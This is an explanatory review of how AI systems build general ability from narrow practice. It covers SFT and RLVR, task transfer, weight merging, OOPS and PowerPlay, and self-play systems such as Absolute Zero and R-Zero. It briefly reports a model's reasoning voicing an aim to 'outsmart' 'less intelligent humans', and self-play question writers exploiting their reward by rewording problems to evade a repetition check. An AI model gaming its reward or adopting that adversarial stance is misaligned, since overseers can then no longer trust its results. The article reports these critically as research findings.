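# How AI systems build general problem-solving ability from narrow tasks, and how learned skills pass between copies

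## What a model learns, where it is stored and what counts as transfer

Developers train today's AI systems partly by practice. A model attempts thousands of sums, puzzles or programming exercises, a checking program marks the answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. The exercises are narrow because a program can mark the answers to only some tasks, but people want a system that can also handle problems it wasn't trained on. Can narrow practice gradually build general problem-solving ability? Because the system is software, thousands of copies can also run at once. If one copy gets better at something, can the others receive the improvement, and can copies that learned different things combine what they learned? The answers depend a good deal on where in the system the learning is stored.

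### Weights, context and agents

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The network's weights are the numbers inside it that determine those probabilities. Training changes the weights, which then stay fixed during ordinary use.

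A model also uses information that is not in its weights. While it works, it reads a context, which contains instructions, documents, earlier conversation and tool results. If the context mentions that a company's financial year starts in April, the model can use that fact for the rest of the task. The next task starts with a fresh context that doesn't include it.

A base model is the result of the first and largest stage of training, in which the network learns to predict a vast body of text. It has learned a great deal, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Later training produces a model that answers "Paris". The base model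 remains an important point of comparison, because later training did not teach the skills the base model already had.

An agent is a model together with the program, called the harness, that lets it use tools and act over many steps. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving agents, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) count memory, stored skills, tools and the workflow that calls the model as parts of the harness. So an agent can improve without any change to its model. *ENGRAM* (2026) sorts existing systems by whether experience changes the model's weights or goes into external records, skills and prompts. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. For example, an agent that reads some files, edits one, runs the tests, sees a failure and edits again has produced a single rollout.

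### Two ways to learn from one sum

Lambert uses the example of finding the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, and they add up to 77.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), someone supplies a worked solution and the model learns to imitate it. The training procedure goes through the solution token by token, looks at the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next, and shifts the weights to raise it. The quantity it tries to make small is

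loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the question and yₜ is the token at position t of the solution. The question's own tokens do not count towards the loss, so the model learns to write answers and not to write questions. This is a dense signal. Where the solution has "28 + 13 = 41", the model gets a correction at "41" in particular. But it is a signal about one solution. Probabilities sum to one, so raising the demonstrated token lowers the alternatives, including the opening of an equally good solution that starts from 19 and adds downwards. Nor does the model get any practice at recovering from its own slips, because the text in front of it during training is always the demonstrator's.

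In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several attempts without being shown a solution, and a program extracts the final number from each and compares it with the correct answer, 77. Attempts that match get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. If two of eight attempts match, the average reward is 0.25. Common algorithms subtract this average from each reward, which leaves +0.75 for each correct attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one. Some versions then rescale these values. The update makes the model more likely to produce the correct attempts and less likely to produce the wrong ones.

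The score applies to a whole attempt, so every token in it receives the same reward, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the model therefore learns that an attempt failed, but not where. An attempt that adds correctly up to 58 and gets only the last step wrong scores the same 0 as one that confuses primes with even numbers. Errors can also go unpunished when they cancel out. A model that leaves out 2 and 7 but counts 9 as a prime still gets 77 and full marks.

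If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, each score equals the average and the problem provides no training signal. Many developers therefore screen their problems in advance and, according to Lambert, keep those that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. RLVR works only on problems that the model already solves occasionally, so harder problems become usable once earlier practice, or some other kind of training, has enabled the model to solve them some of the time.

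RLVR also requires a task whose results can be verified, as *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, acknowledges. A program can check a sum or run tests on code, but it usually cannot check whether an open-ended answer was helpful. A developer who wants a model to give good advice about a lease must either train it against a second model's judgement, which the first model may learn to exploit, or hope that practice on sums and code carries over.

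### Near transfer, far transfer and the ability to improve

"General problem-solving ability" is a loose phrase, and the clearest way to define it is by testing whether a system succeeds on tasks unlike those it practised. We can credit the practice with that success only if we also know how the same model did on those tasks beforehand. For example, a model that writes a decent sonnet after practising sums may already have been able to write one before the practice.

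Psychologists have argued for decades over the same issue in people, and AI researchers have adopted their vocabulary. In *Cognitive Training*, a review of attempts to raise people's general mental abilities through exercises, Gobet and Sala (2022) define near transfer as the transfer of skill between closely related domains, such as from algebra to geometry. Far transfer is between domains that are only loosely related, such as algebra and Chinese. They acknowledge that the distinction is qualitative and that some cases are ambiguous. For a model, near transfer means improvement on new tasks of the kind practised, and far transfer means improvement on tasks of a different kind. If practice on the primes below 20 helps a model with the primes below 50, that is near transfer. If it also helped the model find the flaw in a legal argument, that would be far transfer.

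Distance can come in finer steps. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, built a scale for programming problems with five levels:

- the very problem the model trained on;
- the same problem, with the solution in C++ where the training solution was in Python;
- the same underlying problem inside a completely new story;
- a different problem that calls for the same family of algorithms;
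- a recent programming problem with no deliberate link to the original.

At each level they measure the gain, which is the pass rate after learning minus the pass rate before. They also divide the gain by the largest gain possible from that starting point. A rise from 0.2 to 0.4 is a quarter of the possible gain, while the smaller rise from 0.8 to 0.9 is half.

Zhang and colleagues count the last two levels as far transfer. By Gobet and Sala's standard they look like near transfer, since every problem on the scale is a programming problem. Both usages are defensible, but to interpret a claim that a method "achieves far transfer", a reader needs to know what the model practised and what it was then asked to do. From here on, far transfer has the stricter meaning of a change in the kind of task.

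A better ability to improve is a different achievement again. A model might get better at sums, and at law as well, and be no better at getting better. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the distinction to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in the 2000s reserved the term "recursive self-improvement" for changes that expand a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance on tasks. Liu and colleagues put the point in a formula:

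Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ).

Here X is the thing that changes (such as a model or a harness), Φ is the feedback, and I is the improver, the mechanism that proposes changes, evaluates them and decides which to keep. If the improver stays the same, X can get better for a hundred rounds without any gain in the ability to improve. In the example of the sum, the improver is the developer's training procedure, which stays the same throughout.

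Rising task scores therefore cannot settle whether a revised improver is better than the old one. Liu and colleagues describe a test that starts both improvers from the same system, gives them equal resources, and compares how much each improves it. Equalizing resources is harder than it sounds, because even if both improvers try fifty changes, one may use far more computing on each.

The categories can overlap when an agent edits its own code. Such an agent needs programming skill both for its ordinary tasks and for the edits, so practice at programming could also make it better at improving itself, though this would have to be tested by experiment.

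### From one copy to another

The simplest way to pass on what a model has learned is to copy its weights. Hinton (2023) points out in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that digital hardware lets exactly the same model run on physically different machines. Nobody has to know what the model learned or which weights hold it, and the copy gets all of it, including unwanted behaviors.

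Transfer becomes difficult when two copies have learned different things. Suppose copies A and B start with the same weights, θ₀, and are then trained for a month, A on arithmetic and B on booking travel. Replacing B's weights with A's would add the arithmetic skill but erase the travel booking skill. Keeping both skills in one model requires a set of weights that neither copy has.

Averaging is the obvious thing to try. Write ΔA for the change that a month of arithmetic made to the weights and ΔB for the change from booking travel; researchers call such differences task vectors. The average of the two models is then

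θ₀ + ½(ΔA + ΔB).

If training on arithmetic raised a weight by 0.04 and training on travel booking lowered it by 0.04, averaging the two results returns the weight to its starting value, and both skills lose whatever that change did for them. If only arithmetic changed the weight, averaging keeps half the change. Adding the two changes in full avoids the halving, but opposite changes still cancel, and each skill's changes then operate alongside changes to other weights that were absent during its training. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes this cancelling, which researchers call interference, and some repairs, such as discarding the smallest changes and keeping the majority direction when changes conflict. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) attributes much of the interference to ordinary fine-tuning before the models are combined, which trains each specialist for its own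 task without limiting how its changes affect the others.

Hinton has been far more optimistic about averaging. In the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he describes identical copies that look at different data and share what they learned "by simply averaging their weights", and he says they are millions of times better than people at sharing information. Averaging can work because models fine-tuned from one base share much of their training history. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) explains that one can usually move in a straight line from the weights of one such model to those of another without passing through weights that perform badly. Even so, the merged model commonly does worse on each task than the model fine-tuned for that task. Hinton's picture probably fits best where copies average often and never drift far apart.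 Averaging is harder for A and B after a month on separate jobs.

Training a single copy on everything might avoid the problem, but Lambert and Timbers (2026) report in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* that when one reinforcement-learning run mixes mathematics, code and agent tasks, improving some abilities eventually weakens others. If A instead trains on travel booking after its month of arithmetic, it risks forgetting, which is the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on something new.

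Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. People also use the word loosely for any training on text that a stronger model wrote. In the technical sense, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens, which carry more information than the single token the teacher produced. In on-policy distillation, a variant, the student writes the attempts and the teacher scores every token.

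A student could learn sums from teacher A and travel booking from teacher B without anyone having to reconcile the teachers' weights. The teacher and student can differ in size, though matching probabilities often requires that both models divide text into the same tokens. This method requires a further training run, and the student learns only from the prompts in that run. If those prompts never include cancelled flights, the student may not learn B's skill at handling them.

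The remaining route is to transfer text or code without changing the weights. Agent A produces a written skill, which is a procedure, a checklist or a small program, and B's harness places it in B's context when a suitable task comes up. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) describes four agent designs that accumulate experience in this way. Each stores and retrieves records while its language model stays unchanged.

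Written skills are stored as separate files, so they do not cancel each other as two weight changes can, and a person can read, correct or delete them. To use one, the receiving agent has to find the right file, have room for it in its context, and then act on it, and any of these steps can fail. Some skills are also easier to write down than others. The instruction "Count 2 and 7, and leave out 9, which is not a prime" fits on one line and would correct the faulty sum above. The ability to notice that a total looks wrong, developed over a month of practice, may be much harder to write down.

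## Systems that reuse earlier solutions and set their own next task

Long before language models, researchers looked for ways to make each problem a program solved shorten its search for the next solution. *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (Schmidhuber, 1994) proposed a method called incremental self-improvement. The system runs instructions drawn at random from a general programming language, and a few of these instructions change the probabilities of drawing others later. A sequence of instructions that changes these probabilities helpfully is in effect a learning method. Such a sequence can also change the probability of later sequences of the same kind, so the system can alter how it learns.

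A rule that the system cannot alter determines which changes last. It measures reward per unit of time, including the time spent on learning. It undoes a change unless reward has come in faster since that change than since any earlier one still in place. Schmidhuber tried the system on toy problems, including a small maze. The rule can keep a useless change that happens to come just before a run of easy rewards.

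### How OOPS divides its search time

In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2002), Schmidhuber described OOPS, a method with a firmer guarantee. It searches for programs that solve a series of tasks one after another, where a computer can check each solution.

The search starts from a probability distribution over programs. A program is a string of instructions, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of those instructions. With ten equally likely instructions, any particular three-instruction program has probability 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1/1000. OOPS then follows a rule that Schmidhuber takes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin: no program gets more runtime than its probability times the total search time. If a program p solves the task in t seconds and has probability P(p), the search finds it once the total time T is large enough that

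P(p) × T ≥ t, or T ≥ t / P(p).

A program that runs for one second and has probability 1/1000 therefore takes about 1,000 seconds to find. Now suppose OOPS found and stored this program during an earlier task, and one of the ten instructions runs it. A program containing only that instruction has probability 1/10, so the search takes about 10 seconds.

These figures leave out some overheads. The search begins with a small time limit and doubles it after each failure, because nobody knows in advance how much time will be enough. Schmidhuber calculates that this and two other overheads each multiply the search time by at most 2, or by at most 8 together, not counting hardware overhead. These overheads apply with or without the stored program, so reuse still makes the bound on search time a hundred times smaller.

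When a program solves its task, OOPS freezes it. Later programs can run the frozen code, or copy it and edit the copy, but they cannot change the original. On the next task, OOPS spends half its time on extensions of the most recent successful program and half on fresh programs. It needs to test an extension only on the new task, because on the old tasks the frozen program finishes before execution reaches the added instructions. It tests a fresh program on every task so far.

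OOPS also runs each program while still building it, adding an instruction whenever execution reaches the end of those chosen so far. The opening instructions, called the prefix, can change the probabilities of the instructions that may follow. For example, a prefix might raise the probability of every instruction that occurs in a certain stored program. OOPS restores the old probabilities before it tries a different prefix. A good prefix thus acts as a better search method for the current task, and OOPS finds it the same way it finds solutions.

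### The Towers of Hanoi

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of n disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,073,741,823 for 30 disks. Searching through sequences of moves soon becomes impractical, and planning programs of the time tended to fail beyond 15 disks. But a short program can generate the moves for any number of disks. It moves all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest to the third peg, and then moves the others on top of it, using the same procedure for each smaller stack.

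With the puzzle as its only task, OOPS got no further than three disks in a week on an ordinary personal computer. So Schmidhuber gave it an easier language task first: for a given number n, write n ones followed by n twos. For the first five values of n, it kept extending a program that grew longer and clumsier. At n = 6, starting afresh took less time than extending the old program. After about 0.3 days of total search, OOPS found a five-instruction program that writes a 1, calls itself for n − 1 and then writes a 2. The program works for any n, so the remaining 24 cases, up to n = 30, took about 20 milliseconds.

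OOPS then solved the puzzle for one disk in under a millisecond, but needed more than a day for two. About three days into the experiment, it found a ten-instruction program for three disks that also works for any larger number. It used this program to solve every case up to 30 disks, and the whole experiment took about four days. In *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving*, a shorter account of the same experiment, Schmidhuber describes OOPS as the first general system to learn a universal solver for the puzzle.

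The first three instructions of the puzzle program raise the probabilities of the instructions in the language program, including those that define a procedure and make it call itself, without running the language program. Four of the other seven instructions are among these, and the prefix raises the probability of each from about 0.002 to about 0.084. The prefix itself has a probability of only 0.003, and it makes the puzzle's own instructions somewhat less likely, but the gain is much larger than these losses. The complete program has probability 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹, whereas the seven essential instructions would have probability 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ without the help of the language task. Schmidhuber estimates that this made the search roughly a thousand times faster, so that it took a few days instead of several years.

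The estimate of several years was calculated for one particular program, and nobody ran the search that long. The week-long attempt that stopped at three disks supports it. Both tasks need a procedure that calls itself, though they look unrelated, and a person who knew this chose the language task. Schmidhuber also raised the starting probabilities of some instructions by hand. He notes that someone with hindsight could have kept only the seven essential instructions, giving the solution a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. OOPS could then have solved the ten-disk puzzle in under an hour without first solving easier tasks, so good advance knowledge would have saved more time than the system's own experience did.

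Reuse can only postpone the method's limit, because the new part of a solution still has to be found by search, and search time doubles each time that part's probability halves. Schmidhuber estimates that a computer with the mass of the sun, working at the physical limits of computation, might in one minute find a solution that needs 200 bits of new program, but would fail to find one that needs 300. Useful parts also generally become harder to find as the collection of stored programs grows.

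### Letting the system choose the next task

OOPS depends on somebody to arrange its tasks in a helpful order. Given only the hardest task, it does not invent easier ones to solve first, and a badly chosen series can take longer than the final task would have taken alone. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, made the choice of task part of the search. PowerPlay looks for pairs, each consisting of a new task and a change to the current problem solver, and it accepts a pair only if

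- the old solver cannot solve the new task;
- the changed solver can;
- the changed solver still solves every task accepted before.

Suppose the solver can add single digits and reverse words. A candidate pair might combine the task 27 + 35 with a change that lets the solver carry tens. PowerPlay checks that the old solver fails on this sum, that the new one returns 62, and that the new one still adds single digits and reverses words. If the change breaks word reversal, PowerPlay rejects the pair, even if the new solver gets the sum right. A new task can also be an old one with a tighter limit on time or storage, so making an existing skill more efficient counts as progress.

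Searching for tasks as well as solutions need not be wasteful, because the system can pick any task it cannot yet do, and there is often a simple one with an easily found solution. PowerPlay takes the first pair of task and solution that passes, so it favors tasks that are quick to invent, solve and check. Early on these may be trivial. Schmidhuber expects a solver with limited storage to run out of room for separate solutions and have to use the same code for several tasks.

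The test for forgetting may take the most computation. In the simplest version, the hundredth task requires a hundred tests of the changed solver, and reaching a thousand tasks takes 500,500 tests, plus any run on rejected candidates. To reduce retesting, PowerPlay can record which parts of the solver each task uses and retest only the tasks that a change could affect. Freezing old code, as OOPS does, can sometimes make retesting unnecessary. A mathematical proof that the old abilities survive would also make it unnecessary, if the system can find one.

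The strict version of PowerPlay is built so that it cannot forget how to do any task on its list, a guarantee that ordinary neural network training does not offer. The guarantee covers only the listed tasks. A solver often has other abilities that it never had to demonstrate, and a change can destroy these and still pass PowerPlay's test. In a changing environment the guarantee is narrower, because PowerPlay checks that the solver responds to the recorded inputs with the same actions, and those actions may no longer achieve the goal. Schmidhuber also describes a looser version that may forget some skills if the total resources needed to solve its tasks fall by enough.

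A system could still add thousands of self-set tasks to its list and be no better at anything people want done. Schmidhuber hopes that the skills will carry over to outside tasks, as those of playing children seem to. But he acknowledges that self-set tasks will not help with some outside tasks and may even slow the search for solutions to them. He leaves the question of when self-set tasks help to further analysis and experiment.

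### Absolute Zero

Large language models made it easier to test whether self-set tasks help with tasks from other sources, because a model can write an endless supply of tasks and standard tests already existed to evaluate it afterwards. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model both to propose programming tasks and to solve them. They trace this kind of self-play to Schmidhuber's earlier work. The "zero" means that this stage of training used no human-made tasks, although the base model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code.

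Every task concerns a program p, an input i and the output o that the program produces from it. Take a program that adds up the even numbers in a list. From the input [3, 4, 6] it produces 10. The model practises three types of task on such material:

- **Deduction:** given the program and the input, predict the output. Here the answer is 10.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output, find an input that would produce it. The list [10] is as good an answer as [3, 4, 6].
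- **Induction:** given some pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program. Further pairs, which the model has not seen, test whether its program works in general.

For deduction and abduction, the model writes a program and an input, and Python runs them to get the output. The system discards programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different results when run twice. Python also checks the solutions, so whether an answer counts as correct does not depend on the model's own judgment. The model began with a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged. When it proposes a deduction or abduction task, its prompt includes several of its past tasks and an instruction to write something different.

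To reward the proposer, the training procedure has the same model attempt the task several times and calculates the average success rate, r̄. The reward is

r_propose = 0 if r̄ = 0 or r̄ = 1, and 1 − r̄ otherwise.

With eight attempts, a task the model solves once earns a reward of 0.875, one it solves four times earns 0.5, and one it solves seven times earns 0.125. A task it always or never solves earns nothing. Zhao and colleagues describe the aim as moderate difficulty, but this formula gives the highest reward to tasks the model solves only once. The solver gets 1 for a correct answer and penalties for wrong or badly formatted ones. Training updates a single set of weights for both roles.

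Zhao and colleagues then tested the model on programming and mathematics problems written by people. Practice on self-set tasks raised the average scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model with 7 billion weights that specializes in code, from 56.6 to 61.6 per cent in programming and from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent in mathematics. The general model Qwen2.5-7B gained 3.2 points in programming and 10.9 in mathematics. Both models improved more in mathematics, which they had not practised, although some of that gain may reflect abilities that the base models already had.

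The table compares these models with others that learned from human-made tasks. All are Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion weights, but they did not all start from the same version. The overall score is the average of the other two scores.

| Trained model | Starting version | Human-made tasks | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Absolute Zero | General | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
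| Open-Reasoner-Zero | General | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| CodeR1 | Instruct | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Absolute Zero | Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| AceCoder (rule-based) | Coder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| PRIME-Zero | Coder | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasize that the Coder version of Absolute Zero beat the best earlier model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, by 1.8 points overall. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general version, and when Absolute Zero started there too, it finished 1.8 points behind. In mathematics, several models that practised on human-made mathematics problems scored higher than both Absolute Zero models. The transfer from code to mathematics is a more secure result, as models trained on human-made programming tasks gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average.

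The gain depended partly on the starting model. Among the Coder versions, overall scores rose by 5.7 points for the model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 for the one with 7 billion and 13.2 for the one with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from another family, gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from human-made mathematics problems. Unlike PowerPlay, the method did not protect against losses. The general 7-billion model dropped from 73.2 to 71.3 per cent on one of the programming tests while improving on the others.

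In this system, most of the benefit came from practising on a varied supply of checked tasks, and learning which tasks to set added a little. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment on the general model without rewarding it for choosing good tasks, though it still wrote its own. The overall score fell from 46.8 to 45.4, so about four fifths of the seven-point gain remained. Reducing variety lowered the score further, to 43.8 when the model had no past tasks to steer away from and to 43.3 when it practised only on deduction tasks.

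Zhao and colleagues also report that the Llama model occasionally wrote alarming passages in its reasoning, including one that stated an aim to "outsmart" intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans". They conclude that such systems still need human oversight, even though they don't need humans to supply their tasks.

### When the model has to supply the answers

Running a Python program shows what it outputs, but many questions have no such check. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model without one. They start with two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them, and train each in turn. The Solver answers every question ten times, and they treat its most common answer as correct.

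Suppose that five of the ten answers are 12, three are 14 and two are 9. The official answer is 12, and training makes the Solver more likely to give it. If the true answer is 14, training reinforces a mistake. The Challenger's reward, before a deduction for repetitive questions, is

1 − 2|p̂ − ½|,

where p̂ is the share of answers that agree with the majority. The reward is 1 when half of them agree and 0 when all do. The Solver trains only on questions where between three and seven of the ten answers agree.

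Three rounds of R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics tests by 6.49 points, and also raised its scores on general reasoning tests. Huang and colleagues ran Absolute Zero on the same model and found that R-Zero scored about 3.5 points higher in mathematics. With a model of 8 billion weights, the lead was one point. Absolute Zero did better on the general reasoning tests with the smallest model.

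Meanwhile the official answers were getting worse, because the questions were becoming harder and the majority was more often wrong. Huang and colleagues compared samples with the answers of GPT-4o, a stronger model, and found that 79 per cent were correct in the first round, 69 per cent in the second and 63 per cent in the third. According to VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*, the lead author, Chengsong Huang, acknowledged this as a fundamental problem for systems that train on their own output. In the fourth round the mathematics score dropped sharply.

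Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong answers are the main cause of the drop. In a separate check, with Google's Gemini as the judge, the accuracy of the answers used to train the 4-billion-weight model fell from 71.0 to 48.8 per cent over three rounds while its test scores were still rising. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, began to decline after the first round, when 70.6 per cent of its answers were correct. The researchers suggest that models may also lose variety or amplify their own biases when they train only on what they have written. Majority answers that are sometimes wrong can still be useful for training if they are right more often than a single attempt. On the third round's questions, the majority answer was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the Solver from the round before.

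Using separate weights to write the questions and to answer them helped. When one set of weights did both, the score peaked after the first round, and by the third only 32.6 per cent of the official answers were correct. Absolute Zero also uses one set of weights for both roles, but it relies on Python to determine which answers are correct.

### Bad questions and repeated questions

In *Questioning the Questions*, a later study that looked more closely at the questions themselves, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran R-Zero for up to ten rounds. Their team includes R-Zero's lead author. The best mathematics score was between 49 and 50 per cent in both papers, but they measured the untrained model at 46.17 per cent, compared with 42.57 in the original paper. By their measurement, R-Zero's peak gain was 2.93 points, less than half the gain first reported. After ten rounds, the model scored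 11.57 points below its starting point.

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, examine 200 questions from each of the first five rounds. The share that were valid, meaning that they made sense and gave enough information to answer, fell from 76.5 per cent in the first round to 39.5 per cent in the fifth. Among the fifth-round questions that R-Zero's filter kept, the valid share was even lower, at 27.64 per cent, although the filter was meant to remove bad questions. A likely reason is that a question with a missing condition produces scattered answers, and both the Challenger's reward and the filter select for moderate disagreement among answers.

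To find out whether invalid questions harm training, they had GPT-5.6-Sol repair the 507 invalid questions in a set of 1,273, changing the difficulty as little as possible. Training on the repaired set led to a final average of 49.91 per cent, compared with 46.54 per cent for the original set, which was hardly better than no training. This is more direct evidence of harm than the falling accuracy of the answers, because the two sets differ only in the repaired questions.

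The questions were also becoming repetitive. R-Zero penalizes questions that share much of their wording, but the Challenger could still earn its reward by rewording a problem or changing its numbers. In the fifth round, three types of problem made up 59.5 per cent of the sample, and R-Zero's check counted the most common type as 22 different groups. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes the same weakness and also reports that R-Zero compares questions only within a batch, so the Challenger can reuse problems from earlier rounds. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites work that attributes the plateau in long runs to question writers that exploit their reward.

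The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports a study that treats collapse as the normal outcome of self-play when a system fails to control what enters its training data or to tie its rewards to something real. Some systems, however, have not declined at the point where R-Zero did. In *MM-Zero* (2026), which applies the approach to models that handle both images and text, the score of a model with 8 billion weights on visual mathematics rose from 50.7 to 54.1 per cent in three rounds and was still improving after five. Five rounds are too few to show whether a collapse comes later. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes a system that generated more accurate answers over three rounds, but the system starts with some correctly labelled questions and takes the others from an existing collection.

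Li and colleagues built a repaired version of R-Zero, called R-Quest, that tests each question before rewarding the Challenger. The Solver first learns to reply "invalid" to faulty questions, and if more than half of its responses to a question are "invalid", the question counts against the Challenger. A frozen copy of the base model then compares the question with eight others from the same batch, and the Challenger gets no reward if any of them is the same type of problem. When 10 per cent of a batch is of one type, a question of that type has about a 43 per cent chance of passing this comparison. At 30 per cent, the chance falls to about 6 per cent.

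R-Quest reached its best mathematics score in the tenth and last round, 5.75 points above the untrained model. It also improved more than R-Zero on programming and general reasoning. Like PowerPlay's acceptance test, R-Quest's checks keep out meaningless and repeated tasks, but unlike PowerPlay, R-Quest doesn't verify that old abilities survive each update. It also needs some initial data. GPT-5.6-Sol, a stronger model, labelled the questions used to train the Solver to recognize faulty ones, and some of these questions are reused in every round. This initial training raised the mathematics score by only 0.9 points, so most of the improvement came from the later questions that the system set itself, which the Solver screened using what it had learned from GPT-5.6-Sol's labels.

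## Training on mathematics alone and testing on everything else

Practice on code made the Absolute Zero models better at mathematics, but the two subjects have a lot in common. A harder test is to train a model on mathematics alone and then evaluate it on planning, medicine, conversation and following instructions. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* by auditing more than 20 models that other developers had trained to reason, and by training copies of one base model on the same mathematics problems with different methods.

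### The audit

Huan and colleagues chose twelve tests: four in mathematics, four in other kinds of reasoning (science, programming, planning and medical exams) and four that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage. The audited models started at very different levels, so the researchers defined a Transferability Index to compare them. For each test, they take the trained model's score minus the starting model's score and divide the result by the starting model's score. Averaging these relative gains over a group of tests gives ΔR for that group. The index for other reasoning is then

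TI = 100 × ΔR(other reasoning) / ΔR(mathematics),

and the index for non-reasoning tests has the same form. A value of 50 means that the relative gain outside mathematics was half the gain in mathematics. A negative value means that the model improved at mathematics and got worse at the rest.

The paper lists the index for 15 models. All nine models trained with SFT had a negative index on the non-reasoning tests, from −3.1 to −166.3, while five of the six trained with RL had a positive one. The two groups overlap on other kinds of reasoning, where eight of the nine SFT models had a positive index and one RL model, SimpleRL-7B, had an index of 10.0, lower than any of those eight. These results are therefore better evidence that SFT damages unrelated abilities than that RL spreads reasoning skill more widely.

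The evidence of damage is also flawed, because seven of the nine SFT models started from versions already trained to converse and follow instructions, whereas all six RL models started from base models. A model that starts with more of these abilities can lose more of them. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.0 per cent and the base model scored 47.4 per cent.

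### The same problems, learned in two ways

Huan and colleagues removed this difference in a controlled experiment. They started every run from Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights, and used the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept those with correct final answers. One SFT version learned from solutions with long reasoning and the other from more direct replies. For RL, the model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. Training went through the problems about one and a half times with both methods. The scores, in per cent, come from the 2025 version of the paper.

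| Test | Subject | Base | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, direct replies | RL |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME24 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME25 | Competition mathematics | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad mathematics | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
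| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Medical exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | Spotting false statements | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

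Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on long reasoning improved competition mathematics scores almost as much as reinforcement learning (RL) did. But the SFT model's score for following instructions fell by 27 points and its programming score by 8, while the RL model improved on all twelve tests.

Some of the very low scores may reflect how a model answers more than what it can do. Huan and colleagues also tested the released version of Qwen3-14B, which can reason at length first or answer directly. With the same weights, it scored 90.5 on IFEval when answering directly and 42.9 when reasoning first. On HaluEval, the scores were 70.7 and 5.5. The SFT model that learned long reasoning scored about the same on IFEval (42.3), so it may have picked up a habit that lowers its score. This can't be the whole explanation, because the version that learned from direct replies did just as badly.

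### Recomputing the index

For the RL model, the relative gains on the four mathematics tests are 328, 309, 45 and 21 per cent, an average of 176. On the other reasoning tests, they are 35 per cent for science, 37 for programming, 511 for planning and 7 for medicine, an average of 148. Dividing 148 by 176 and multiplying by 100 gives an index of about 84, compared with 79.6 in the paper. The paper also gives the RL model's average score on the four non-mathematics tests as 60.0, but the scores in the table average 51.0. Using 51.0 reduces the RL model's lead over the better SFT version from 14.7 points to 5.7.

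A larger problem is that most of the index comes from the planning test, ACPBench. Without it, the index drops from about 84 to about 15. The base model scored 10.7 per cent on the test's multiple-choice questions, which is less than random guessing would earn with nine options or fewer. It probably failed to give its answers in a form the scoring program could read. All three trained versions scored between 65 and 70, including the one that had barely improved at mathematics, so the jump seems to come more from learning the answer format than from learning to plan.

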